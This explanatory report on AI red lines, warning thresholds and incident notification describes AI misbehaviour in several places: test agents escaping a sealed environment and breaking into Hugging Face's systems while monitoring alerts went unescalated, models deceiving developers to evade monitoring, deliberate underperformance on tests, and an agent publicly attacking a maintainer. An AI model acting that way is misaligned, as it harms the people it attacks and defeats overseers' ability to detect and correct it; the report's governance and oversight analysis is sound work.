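# Disclosing AI Red-Line and Threshold Crossings: Notification Within and Between States

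## Red lines, warning thresholds and the path of a report

An AI red line is a capability, behaviour or use of artificial intelligence that a government, a company or the parties to an agreement have declared must not occur. Several leading AI companies have adopted such limits, and governments have promised to develop some together. A limit does little good if nobody outside the company learns that a model has passed it. Other proposals and rules therefore cover disclosure, including who has to detect a crossing, whom they must tell and how quickly, and whether other countries are informed. A recurring difficulty is that a report detailed enough to help others prepare may also reveal secrets or a dangerous technique, or push a rival to move faster by showing that it has fallen behind.

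### The basic terms

Suppose a government has adopted the red line that no AI system should be able to copy itself without human approval. A developer can test for this by putting a new model in a sealed computer environment and checking whether it can complete four tasks: reach the files that contain it, rent a server, move the files there and start the copy running. An *early-warning threshold* is a measurable level below the red line, set there to give people time to act. Here it might be completing three of the four tasks without help. A *crossing* occurs when a model reaches the threshold or the red line, even if no one has been harmed. In this example, the model crosses the threshold when it completes the third task.

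An *incident* is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, or acts outside its authorised limits. If the same model, while doing office work for a customer, copied itself to a server it had no permission to use, that would be an incident. If the attempt failed only because a password had expired, it would be a *near miss*, an event that could have caused serious harm and did not. (Strictly it would be an incident as well, since the model went outside its limits. The categories overlap.)

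### Four kinds of event

Writers on red lines usually sort them into forbidden uses and forbidden behaviours. A group of researchers explained the difference in *AI red lines*, a March 2025 article for the World Economic Forum. Rules about uses restrict what people may do with AI, as the EU's AI Act does for video surveillance, while rules about behaviours restrict what the system itself may do. For example, an AI agent must not spy through webcams, even if that would help it finish a legitimate task. The researchers expected governments to enforce rules about uses mostly through penalties after the fact, and rules about behaviours partly through design requirements beforehand.

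For disclosure, two groups are too few. At least four different things can happen that somebody may need to report:

- A model gains a dangerous capability. Its developer finds in testing that it could guide a novice through making a pathogen, though nobody has yet asked it to.
- A model acts outside its limits, like the agent with the webcam.
- A person uses a model for a forbidden purpose, such as producing child sexual abuse material.
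- A developer breaks its own safety commitment. OpenAI has written that, above a critical level of cyberattack capability, it will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards, a passage that the organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched in 2025, quote as a red line already in operation. If the company carried on regardless, it would have something to disclose even if the model had never left the building.

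In practice, forbidden uses, new capabilities and broken commitments differ mainly in who can see them. Victims, police or an online platform may notice a forbidden use before the developer does. A new capability is usually visible only to the developer and whoever it has allowed to test the model. Employees may be the only witnesses to a broken commitment, and a company that reports one is reporting itself. One episode can also belong to several of these categories. If a user tricks a model into giving real help with a weapon, that is both a forbidden use and evidence of a capability. It is also a broken commitment if the developer had skipped a safeguard it had promised.

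### Where the red lines came from

Bans on particular uses are the older part. UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a recommendation in 2021 that calls for prohibiting AI social scoring and mass surveillance. Limits on what the systems themselves can do took something like their present form in March 2024, when the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among leading scientists, issued IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) from Beijing. The scientists listed five things that no AI system should do or be able to do:

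- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of the other four.

The last item creates a problem for everyone who later relies on the evidence, because a model that has crossed that line can make the evidence about the other red lines unreliable. The red lines on copying, cyberattacks and deception are also defined by what a system is *able* to do, so a crossing can happen in a laboratory without harming anyone. The scientists wanted governments to register the largest models and training runs, and they put the burden of proof on developers, but they did not ask anyone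 to report a crossing.

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, 27 governments and the European Union committed themselves in a ministerial statement to identifying shared thresholds at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. Twenty technology organisations also signed voluntary commitments, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. The companies agreed to set out the point at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". A company that reaches such a threshold therefore breaks its commitment only if it continues without the safeguards. Each company set its own thresholds, and *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda of November 2025, still listed merging them into one minimum standard as work to be done.

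The scientists first raised reporting at their meeting in Venice in September 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* proposed early-warning thresholds by that name, and said developers should have to show their national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), a summary of the meeting, adds that those authorities would jointly agree on incident reporting, contingency plans and "tripwires", meaning conditions set in advance that force someone to act.

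The Global Call followed on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. Two civil-society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, led it. They asked governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed at the start, and over 300 have now signed. The campaign gives examples of red lines but endorses none in particular, and leaves scientists and diplomats to define them.

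The campaign's organisers then held six workshops in five countries within six months. They report that the same six subjects came up independently at every one. "Independently" slightly overstates this, since the campaign convened all the workshops, but the subjects do overlap with those on the other lists. In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries took part in the London workshop. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* records their discussion and warns that the red lines in it do not represent full consensus.

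| Subject | IDAIS, Beijing | World Economic Forum | Global Call | London workshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication or self-improvement | Yes | Self-replication only | Yes | Yes |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | No | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation of large populations | No | No | Yes | Yes |
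| Children's safety | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The top three rows recur widely, in industry documents as well as campaigners' lists. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists nearly the same three as "capabilities of concern": weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and model autonomy.

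Texts that agree on the subject of a red line can still draw the line in different places. If an AI agent breaks into one company's server during a test and takes nothing, it has crossed a red line under the World Economic Forum article's wording, because any unauthorised access counts. Under the Beijing wording, it has crossed one only if the break-in shows it could do serious damage. It may not qualify at all under the Global Call's example, which covers the uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. The problem is worst for weapons of mass destruction, where almost everybody wants a line. The World Economic Forum's contributors concede that "advising on weapons of mass destruction" is hard to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on what the user already knows and intends.

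As of late November 2026, no binding global list of AI red lines exists. The EU's AI Act bans certain uses within the Union, and a Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights binds the states that join it, but other efforts are calls and pledges. In September, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). On 9 November, governments and AI companies met in Paris, and the signatories of the closing declaration promised to strengthen early warning and the notification of serious incidents, including possible losses of control. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes commitments on evaluation, information and responsibility but mentions no list of prohibitions.

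Negotiations over military AI show how slowly states move toward binding limits. On 20 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is one side's account of the conversation. A day later, UN talks on autonomous weapons closed with an agreement to spend two more years on a possible accord and no commitment to binding limits, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported. The UN has discussed these weapons since 2013. Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* attributes part of the difficulty to governments' disagreement about what makes AI dangerous, especially between richer and poorer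 countries. The Global Call's deadline is about five weeks away and will almost certainly be missed.

### The seven steps of a report

Without a global list, a report starts from whatever limit a company or a national law has set. It can then pass through seven steps, which the imagined self-copying model from earlier can illustrate.

1. **Detect.** The developer's testers or monitoring staff see the first sign, here a log showing that the model has moved its own files. An outside evaluator, a customer or a victim may get there first.
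2. **Confirm.** Engineers repeat the test and check that the result is real. A badly built test environment can make a harmless model look dangerous, or the reverse.
3. **Decide.** Senior managers, with their lawyers and safety staff, compare the result with the written trigger, the condition that makes a report due. They work for the company that will bear the cost of reporting.
4. **Notify the national authority.** The developer sends a report to the public body that receives them, within a fixed time where a reporting law applies.
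5. **Assess and respond.** Officials judge how serious the matter is and who else is exposed, while the developer contains the model.
6. **Notify other states.** The government's point of contact, a named office, tells its counterparts abroad. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, as reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).
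7. **Follow up and publish.** The developer corrects its early findings, and the authority, or a clearinghouse that collects reports from many sources, publishes what it safely can.

Real events will not follow this order. A developer that finds a model copying itself should cut the connection at once, before anyone drafts a report. An employee who thinks management made the wrong decision at step three may go straight to the authority, and the governments in Paris said they planned secure channels for people who do so.

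### Sharing, reporting and response

People often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably, and the Frontier Model Forum wrote its brief largely to separate them. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments. It runs in several directions, is not tied to a particular event, and depends on trust. Incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated authority that a qualifying incident has occurred. It typically goes one way, from company to government, usually because a rule requires it. Incident response is containing the problem and recovering from it in real time, and the affected developer mostly leads it.

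The seven-step path is mainly incident reporting. Step four matches the Forum's definition of that term almost exactly, while step five adds response and step seven contributes to sharing. Step six doesn't really fit the Forum's scheme, because reports there typically go no further than the authority.

A worse mismatch comes at the beginning, because the Forum's definition requires an incident that has already occurred, while early-warning thresholds exist to alert someone before one does. The Forum would leave most near misses and precursor events to voluntary sharing, for two serious reasons. Broad mandatory triggers would bury important reports under trivial ones, and companies would volunteer less if telling a peer about an early sign created a duty to report it to a regulator. The Future Society argues that near misses can show pressure building towards a red line, which is a reason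 to let governments see them. The two positions are not complete opposites, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, discusses mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels as parts of the same design problem.

But the Frontier Model Forum's answer works only if the voluntary channel reaches a government, and so far nothing requires it to. The Forum's members are the companies that would carry a wider duty to report. They share information with one another under a March 2025 agreement, but the Forum says it is still exploring sharing with governments. In slides for a US government workshop in May 2026, it stated that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting. A developer could therefore find a dangerous new capability and tell its main competitors through the Forum without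 having to tell its own government.

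## Choosing what must be reported

The wording of the reporting trigger determines whether a developer must tell anyone about a model that moves its own files. If the trigger is too narrow, the authority learns of a crossing only when it causes damage. As the Frontier Model Forum warned, a trigger that is too broad produces trivial reports that obscure the important ones.

### Writing the condition

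Take the self-copying threshold again. A government could require developers to report "any model that poses a serious risk of self-replication". Two honest engineers could read the same log and disagree about whether the model had met that description, and the company would have every reason to side with the one who said no. A more usable rule might read:

> A developer must report within 15 days if a model completes any three of the four listed tasks without human help in any test run. The 15 days begin when a member of staff first sees the result. The duty covers models that the developer uses only internally, and it applies even if no one has come to harm.

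The rule includes "in any test run" because a model that copies itself once in twenty attempts can still copy itself, and a rule based on average success would not cover it. The starting point of the reporting clock probably matters most. If the clock started when staff *confirmed* the result, a developer could delay the report by testing longer. Starting it when staff first see the result prevents this, though some reports will turn out to be wrong.

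A precise rule can also be read too narrowly. A model might complete two tasks and talk an employee into doing the third, which arguably counts as human help. Drafters can guard against this by adding a broader clause to the test, such as "or any result that shows a comparable ability".

### Harm or warning, number or judgement

Whoever drafts a reporting trigger has to decide whether someone must be hurt before a report is due, and whether a measurement or a person's judgement determines if the trigger has been met. The two choices are independent, so there are four combinations.

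| Trigger | Example | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| After harm, by number | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | Disasters, with little room for argument | Anything smaller, and harm that the developer cannot count |
| After harm, by judgement | "Serious harm to a person's health", in the EU's AI Act | Unfamiliar kinds of injury | Injuries the developer never hears of or decides were not serious |
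| Before harm, by number | Three of four self-copying tasks completed | Known dangers, early | Dangers nobody has built a test for, and models that do badly on purpose |
| Before harm, by judgement | Deception that shows a greater risk of catastrophe | Warning signs nobody foresaw | Signs that the developer explains away |

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the largest models, mixes these. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from an online archive of AI laws, defines four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a developer must report:

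- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

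Only the rule on deception applies before anyone is hurt, and it exempts behaviour that appears in a test designed to bring it out. A developer that tested for deception and found it would not have to report it under this rule, although the scientists who met in Beijing would call consistent deception of that kind a red line. Legislators made the exception because safety teams routinely provoke bad behaviour, and having to report it each time might discourage them from testing.

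The harm condition for stolen weights was a late change to the bill, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The condition has some merit, since without it "unauthorized access" would include an employee opening a file she had no permission to read. But it also leaves a large gap, because a developer may discover within hours that a thief has copied its best model and never learn what the thief did with it. Under this definition, the developer must report the theft only once it discovers that the theft has hurt somebody.

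### Eight questions for an international trigger

Deciding when to involve other countries is harder still. A research team led by Francesca Gomez has made the fullest attempt so far to write down criteria. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, by Gomez and Machado, summarises a long 2026 preprint that sets out eight criteria and identifies three faults in existing reporting rules. A shorter version for a machine-learning workshop, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, lists four faults. The criteria and test results described here come from the preprint, and the list of four faults comes from the workshop paper.

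An official works through the criteria in order until one produces an outcome. *Escalate* means the incident needs international coordination. *Alert* means other countries or developers should be warned. *Discard* means dropping the incident from the international process, though a national authority may still pursue it.

1. **Was AI a causal factor?** If not, discard. If the evidence is thin, keep the case open while someone investigates.
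2. **Is the system in scope?** Some laws leave out military or national-security systems. The team proposes no exclusions.
3. **Does the incident call for immediate escalation?** It does if a model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone has taken the weights of a dangerous model and nobody has confirmed containment, or if the developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct or shut down a system. Nobody has to show harm.
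4. **Is it part of a pattern?** Officials add together the harm from incidents with the same root cause. The time window is about 30 days for a shared technical fault, 60 for a similar setting or group of users and 90 for the same behaviour in different models.
5. **How bad is the harm?** Officials first check that it belongs to a recognised category, such as physical injury or loss of privacy, then rate it from 1 to 5. A rating of 4 or 5 in any one category means escalate.
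6. **Is it spreading across borders?** Confirmed harm in two or more jurisdictions means escalate. So does harm that is still spreading abroad, if containing it needs action in another country or the damage is irreversible. Other harm still spreading across borders earns an alert.
7. **Does irreversible harm in one country affect others?** If so, escalate, even if the incident itself has stopped.
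8. **Was it a near miss that could happen elsewhere?** If the averted harm would have rated 4 or 5 and other systems may have the same weakness, alert. Otherwise, discard.

Much of this is a test of whether a country needs other countries' help. A severe accident that one country can observe and contain by itself may matter less to its neighbours than a moderate one that nobody can stop without them. Need is a sensible basis for an international trigger, although severity alone is still enough to escalate at question five.

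The team then tried the criteria on ten publicly documented incidents, varying details such as the number of countries affected to see when the outcome changed.

| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-linked hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code to speed up spying on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, some of them children, at about 6,700 an hour at the peak | Escalate |
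| Chatbot users in many countries suffered psychological harm, with reports of hospitalisations and deaths | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funded a campaign of AI-written fake news | Escalate |
| A network of over 280 websites planted Kremlin-aligned falsehoods for AI companies to collect as training data | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left open a database with 1.5 million access tokens, which security researchers found | Alert |
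| An AI agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Indian police disrupted an alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI systems to select targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada | Discard |

The criteria worked best where a distinct event had a traceable cause, as with the spying campaign. They worked poorly for the sexualised images and the psychological harm. Neither case reached level 4 in any category, because the top of the scale measures tangible losses and has no good way to count distress or humiliation. Both rated 3 in several categories, but the scale cannot add across categories, and it gives no extra weight to child victims. The researchers say both cases were escalated because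 of their cross-border spread, but elsewhere they say the images passed the severity test once the harm was added together. These accounts contradict each other, which matters to anyone who plans to rely on the severity test.

The military case has a similar problem. The written criterion excludes no domain, but the team discarded the targeting systems under a military exclusion, even though it estimated that the case would otherwise have been the most severe of the ten. Discarding the school shooting is easier to defend, because AI didn't cause it and no foreign government needed to act. But OpenAI had closed the user's account over violent activity and decided that the case fell short of its own standard for calling the police, which is the kind of decision a *domestic* trigger has to settle.

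Ten incidents are too few to give a success rate, and the researchers picked them partly to show where the criteria are hard to apply. They also rated the incidents themselves. They acknowledge that other assessors might judge differently and suggest that officials and companies try the criteria in exercises. More importantly, every incident was already public, so the test can't show how many events would have gone unnoticed. None of the ten involved stolen model weights or a dangerous capability found in testing, which are the cases where reporting triggers that don't require harm matter most.

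### Four faults in existing rules

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* argues that the reporting rules in California and the EU will miss incidents for four reasons. The most serious is that the rules mostly require reports only after harm is confirmed. The company that detects a theft or a loss of control often can't see the injuries that follow, and people who see those injuries may not know about the theft. The researchers would drop the harm requirement where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no one can see the whole chain of events.

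The California statute supports this more strongly than the researchers realised. For stolen weights, the definition that governs reporting, in the Business and Professions Code, mentions only death or bodily injury, and a California State Assembly committee analysis gives the same wording. A thief could therefore use a stolen model to empty thousands of bank accounts without triggering the reporting rule. The researchers read the rule as also covering damage to property, but that wording comes from a section of the Labor Code that protects whistleblowers. The law's figures of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, define a catastrophic risk and do not apply to theft of weights or loss of control, where a single injury is enough.

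A rule can also fail by judging each incident alone. Millions of fake images are a public problem, even if each one may seem a matter for the platform that hosts it. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by the damage from "a single incident", which leaves no obvious way to add up small ones. EU rules already require banks to combine computer failures with the same cause over a rolling six months. An AI company, however, can see only its own share of a pattern. If three developers each notice a few users getting similar help with malware, only a body that receives reports from all three could connect them.

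Another fault is legal language that nobody can apply in a hurry. Under the EU's AI Act, one kind of serious incident is an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". An engineer looking at an alarming log can't work out whether that has happened. Gomez and Machado recommend agreeing on measurable proxies beforehand. These would have to supplement the legal definition, since a company that watched only the proxies could miss a violation they didn't cover.

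The preprint does not separately list the fault that concerns harm with no clear beginning or end. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around half a million people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the existence of such users triggered a report, developers would be reporting constantly, but if it didn't, a sharp deterioration might go unreported. The workshop paper borrows a solution from banking, where regulators expect some fraud and react when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. Developers might, for example, have to report if the rate stayed above 0.1% for four weeks.

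This is a good idea, but it would be difficult to put into practice. Anthropic has published figures on a different problem, conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or decisions, and measures them per conversation rather than per user. An authority couldn't compare those figures with OpenAI's or set one tolerance for both. Officials might also treat today's level of harm as acceptable because it is the baseline. If they reset the baseline every year, a slow rise might never trigger a report.

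A reporting trigger, however well worded, won't work if developers lack the information it depends on. Gomez and Machado note that some state influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems, and that intelligence agencies and journalists found them instead. An authority that receives reports only from developers will not learn of these campaigns.

The eight criteria also miss threshold crossings that happen without an incident, a gap the researchers do not discuss because their process begins with an incident. Suppose the self-copying model completes three of its four tasks in a sealed test. Its developer still has control, nobody has been hurt, and the result could hardly be called a near miss, so an official following the criteria would discard the case. Crossing an early-warning threshold therefore needs its own reporting trigger, and somebody has to decide where to set it.

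### How early a warning must come

Once a model passes the warning threshold, three delays use up the time left before it reaches the red line:

- the interval between tests, since a model may cross the threshold the day after one;
- the reporting clock;
- the time that authorities and others need to prepare.

Call the total T days. If the capability doubles every D days, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) while everyone is catching up. The warning therefore has to sit below the red line by at least that factor:

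**warning level = red line ÷ 2^(T/D)**

Suppose a government sets a red line at models that can complete 40-hour software tasks on their own. If developers test every 60 days and have 15 days to report, and defenders need 90 days to prepare, then T is 60 + 15 + 90 = 165 days.

The remaining number is the doubling time. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, tracks the length of task that a model completes half the time, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and about every 196 days since 2019. METR later corrected its method, which lowered some recent scores by up to a fifth, so 89 days may be slightly too short. Newer estimates are closer to 120 days. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gave 4.2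 months for a stricter version of the measure, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gave roughly four months.

| Doubling time | Growth in 165 days | Warning level for a 40-hour red line |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 3.6 times | 11 hours |
| 120 days | 2.6 times | 15 hours |
| 196 days | 1.8 times | 22 hours |

A government that is unsure of the doubling time should favour the shorter estimate, because some unnecessary preparation is better than a warning that comes too late to be useful. It should also expect to act soon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, so that model would already have triggered a warning set at 15 hours.

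The formula also helps to show which delays are worth shortening. With a doubling time of 120 days, cutting the reporting clock from 15 days to one moves the warning only from 15 hours to about 17. Testing every two weeks instead of every 60 days moves it to 20. Legislators argue a good deal about reporting deadlines, but for gradual growth in a capability the frequency of testing matters much more. (For an incident already under way, the deadline matters a great deal.)

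All of this assumes that capability grows smoothly, but developers test a series of separate models. If one model manages 14-hour tasks and its successor manages 42-hour tasks, the developer goes from below the warning level to beyond the red line in one step. Testing partly trained versions helps, because the developer may then see a model pass the warning level during training. Setting the warning level lower also helps, but a large enough jump will still cross both levels at once.

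Weak testing does as much damage. If testers give a model poor tools or too few attempts and measure only half its real ability, they lose a full doubling period. In the 120-day case, that is 120 of the 165 days, leaving 45 for everything else. A model that deliberately underperforms could use up the whole margin. METR also considers its results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The 15-hour warning is just below that limit, but the 40-hour red line is well above it, so a government that adopted this line would have no good way of telling whether a model had crossed it.

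Other red lines have no trend to work from. Nobody has a comparable doubling time for help with biological weapons, partly because the result depends so much on who is asking. The best substitute there is probably a list of intermediate steps, like the four self-copying tasks, with a generous margin.

### False alarms

Setting warning thresholds low and testing often produces more test results, and some of them will be wrong. Suppose an authority's rules produce 200 results a year across all developers, of which only four are true crossings, and the test detects 90% of true crossings but gives a false alarm on 5% of the rest. On average, the authority will receive 3.6 true reports a year (90% of four) and 9.8 false ones (5% of 196). Nearly three-quarters of its reports will be wrong because harmless results are so much more common than true crossings.

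A second test can separate true reports from false ones. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, requiring both tests to be positive leaves about 3.2 true reports and 0.5 false ones. An authority could also require a report when *either* test is positive, which would catch nearly every true case but produce many more false alarms.

| Rule for reporting | True crossings reported, out of 4 | False reports | Share of reports that are true |
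|---|---|---|---|
| One test, positive | 3.6 | 9.8 | 27% |
| Two tests, both positive | 3.2 | 0.5 | 87% |
| Two tests, either positive | 4.0 | 19.1 | 17% |

Requiring both tests to be positive means missing about a fifth of true crossings, twice as many as with one test. If the second test takes 30 days, it also raises T from 165 to 195 days, so the warning threshold for the 40-hour red line has to drop from 15 hours to 13.

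The weakest assumption here is that repeated tests are independent. If the developer repeats its test in the same faulty environment, it will probably get the same wrong answer and feel more confident about it. A second team with its own tools would do better, but both teams might still miss abilities that the model hides.

Given these figures, reports at home and abroad should probably have different triggers. A national authority can handle reports triggered by a single positive test, since there would be only about 13 a year. Officials can call the developer, ask for the logs and close most cases quickly. A false alarm sent to another government does much more harm. The recipient may suspect a bluff or speed up its own programme, and after a few false alarms it may stop paying attention. If notifications went abroad only after a second positive test, there would be fewer than four a year,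 with a false one about every two years. The national authority would still have a record of the crossings that the second test missed, and could watch for further signs.

An international trigger should also consider need, as several of the eight criteria do. A confirmed crossing that only the home government can act on may not justify revealing how far a developer has got. The main argument against waiting for a second test is that other countries lose that time to prepare, and those with fewer experts may need longer. A limited alert could partly address this by telling them that a result is under review without describing it.

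Some events should be reported without waiting for any second test. If someone has stolen the weights of a dangerous model, or the developer has lost control of one, a month of checking could do more harm than a false alarm. Officials would need to send the notification at once, say in it how uncertain they are, and correct it later.

The error rates in this example are invented, and a real authority would have to estimate its own. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026), based on closed discussions among experts, describes red lines as thresholds in theory and incident monitoring as the source of evidence for refining and enforcing them. Mistaken reports are worth keeping as part of that evidence. An authority that records how each report turned out can estimate how often the tests raise false alarms, and adjust the trigger. Crossings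 that the tests miss generate no reports, so their number will be much harder to estimate.

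## How developers detect a crossing and decide to notify

An accurate test helps only if someone reads the result and passes it on. In the summer of 2026, several companies discovered that their AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into other organisations' computers during tests or training. Some of the break-ins had happened months earlier, and the evidence had been in the companies' own logs.

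### From an alert to a decision

The fullest account of how a warning travels through a company concerns OpenAI and Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability left their sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, its staff had four chances to notice:

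- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal software server, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, told the supplier about the flaw the next day and restarted the tests on 7 July.
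- On 19 July, another alert led responders to start shutting the tests down, about five and a half hours later.

The break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, after the third of these and before the fourth.

OpenAI's tools and staff detected something every time, so the main failure before the break-in was in escalation. The people who responded on 27 June knew about the message board, but OpenAI writes that a week later the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know that it existed or why it mattered. On 5 July the company treated the problem as a flaw in a supplier's software. There was such a flaw, but AI agents were also attacking their developer's servers. OpenAI says this kind of behaviour doesn't fit the usual categories of "safety" and "security", and that recognising it takes people from several teams.

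That is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI has checked it. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to review the incident, but only for 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review therefore leaves out the earlier warnings and the decision to notify. OpenAI's own account is at least unflattering, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised it as a failure to act on several signs.

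OpenAI is writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, such as an agent trying to get round a boundary, with a response for each level of severity. It also plans to decide which teams must take part and who may pause a test, and it is building a system that ends a test automatically if the people it pages don't answer. The automatic stop could matter a good deal, since 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends. OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This may be true, but the company worked it out afterwards, when it knew what to look for.

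The new protocol will also specify who coordinates notices to affected parties "where appropriate". Its list of decisions doesn't include telling a government. Unless somebody has that job, even a well-run response could contain an incident and inform the victim without notifying the authorities.

Developers handle dangerous capabilities differently from incidents. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff assesses a model's capabilities and whether its safeguards are adequate, then makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. A board committee oversees them. The response to an incident may therefore depend on whoever is on call at the weekend, who may not recognize its importance. The executives who consider a capability crossing understand its importance, but they also have a commercial interest in releasing the model.

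### When the clock starts

If OpenAI had been subject to a 15-day reporting rule, like the one for self-copying models in the earlier example, its deadline would have depended almost entirely on when the count began.

| Possible start of the clock | Date | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| A team sees an agent on the internet | About 26 May | 10 June |
| Responders trace an alert to the test | 27 June | 12 July |
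| The break-in at Hugging Face begins | 11 July | 26 July |
| The alert that led to the discovery | 19 July | 3 August |
| OpenAI links its agents to the break-in | 20 July | 4 August |

The deadlines are up to 55 days apart. A report sent on 10 June would have reached an authority a month before anyone attacked Hugging Face. But it would have described only a test agent on the internet, and a busy official might have closed the case.

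Drafters can choose among three starting points for the notification clock. One is the *event* itself, which prevents a company from delaying the clock by claiming ignorance and gives it a reason to monitor its models closely. But a developer that discovers an old incident has already missed its deadline, which gives it a strong reason not to look for one. Anthropic found three break-ins in July because it chose to search 141,006 old test runs. If a 15-day clock had run from the event, notification of at least the earliest break-in, which dated from April, would already have been overdue. A capability crossing often has no datable event, since a model may acquire an ability at any point in weeks of training.

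Starting the clock at *first suspicion* avoids both problems, but the company controls what counts as a suspicion. It could make its alerts less sensitive, discourage engineers from writing down their worries, or argue that the people who noticed were too junior for their knowledge to count. The OpenAI case shows that this last argument could arise innocently, because the responders knew things their leaders did not. The rule therefore has to specify whose knowledge starts the clock. The safest choice is to count what any employee or contractor knows, along with any automated alert that later proves to be connected to the crossing.

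Starting the notification clock at *confirmation* produces the most accurate reports, but it encourages endless retesting and can cause long delays even when developers act in good faith. OpenAI was slow to report a break-in at a government website. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted "to understand more of the facts" first (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He now thinks it is better to inform people while the information is still partial.

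A first notice soon after suspicion, with a fuller report after confirmation, would avoid most of this. For old incidents, the notification deadline could run from the date a review finds them, so that a company isn't punished for looking for them. The authority would also need to limit how long a suspicion can stay open. If staff cannot rule out a crossing within, say, five days, the developer should have to treat the incident as a crossing.

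### What developers promise to tell governments

Few developers have promised to tell a government when a model reaches a dangerous threshold. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, compared their commitments in November 2025.

| Developer | Promise to notify a government, as of November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Will notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needs stronger protection than the company's second safety level |
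| Google DeepMind | Will "aim to share relevant information" with appropriate authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety |
| OpenAI, Meta, xAI | None found |
| Z.ai | None found for thresholds, but the company said it had a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | None found beyond Chinese legal duties, which mainly concern unlawful content |

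Companies revise these policies often. Anthropic rewrote its own in February 2026, so the promise in the table may no longer stand.

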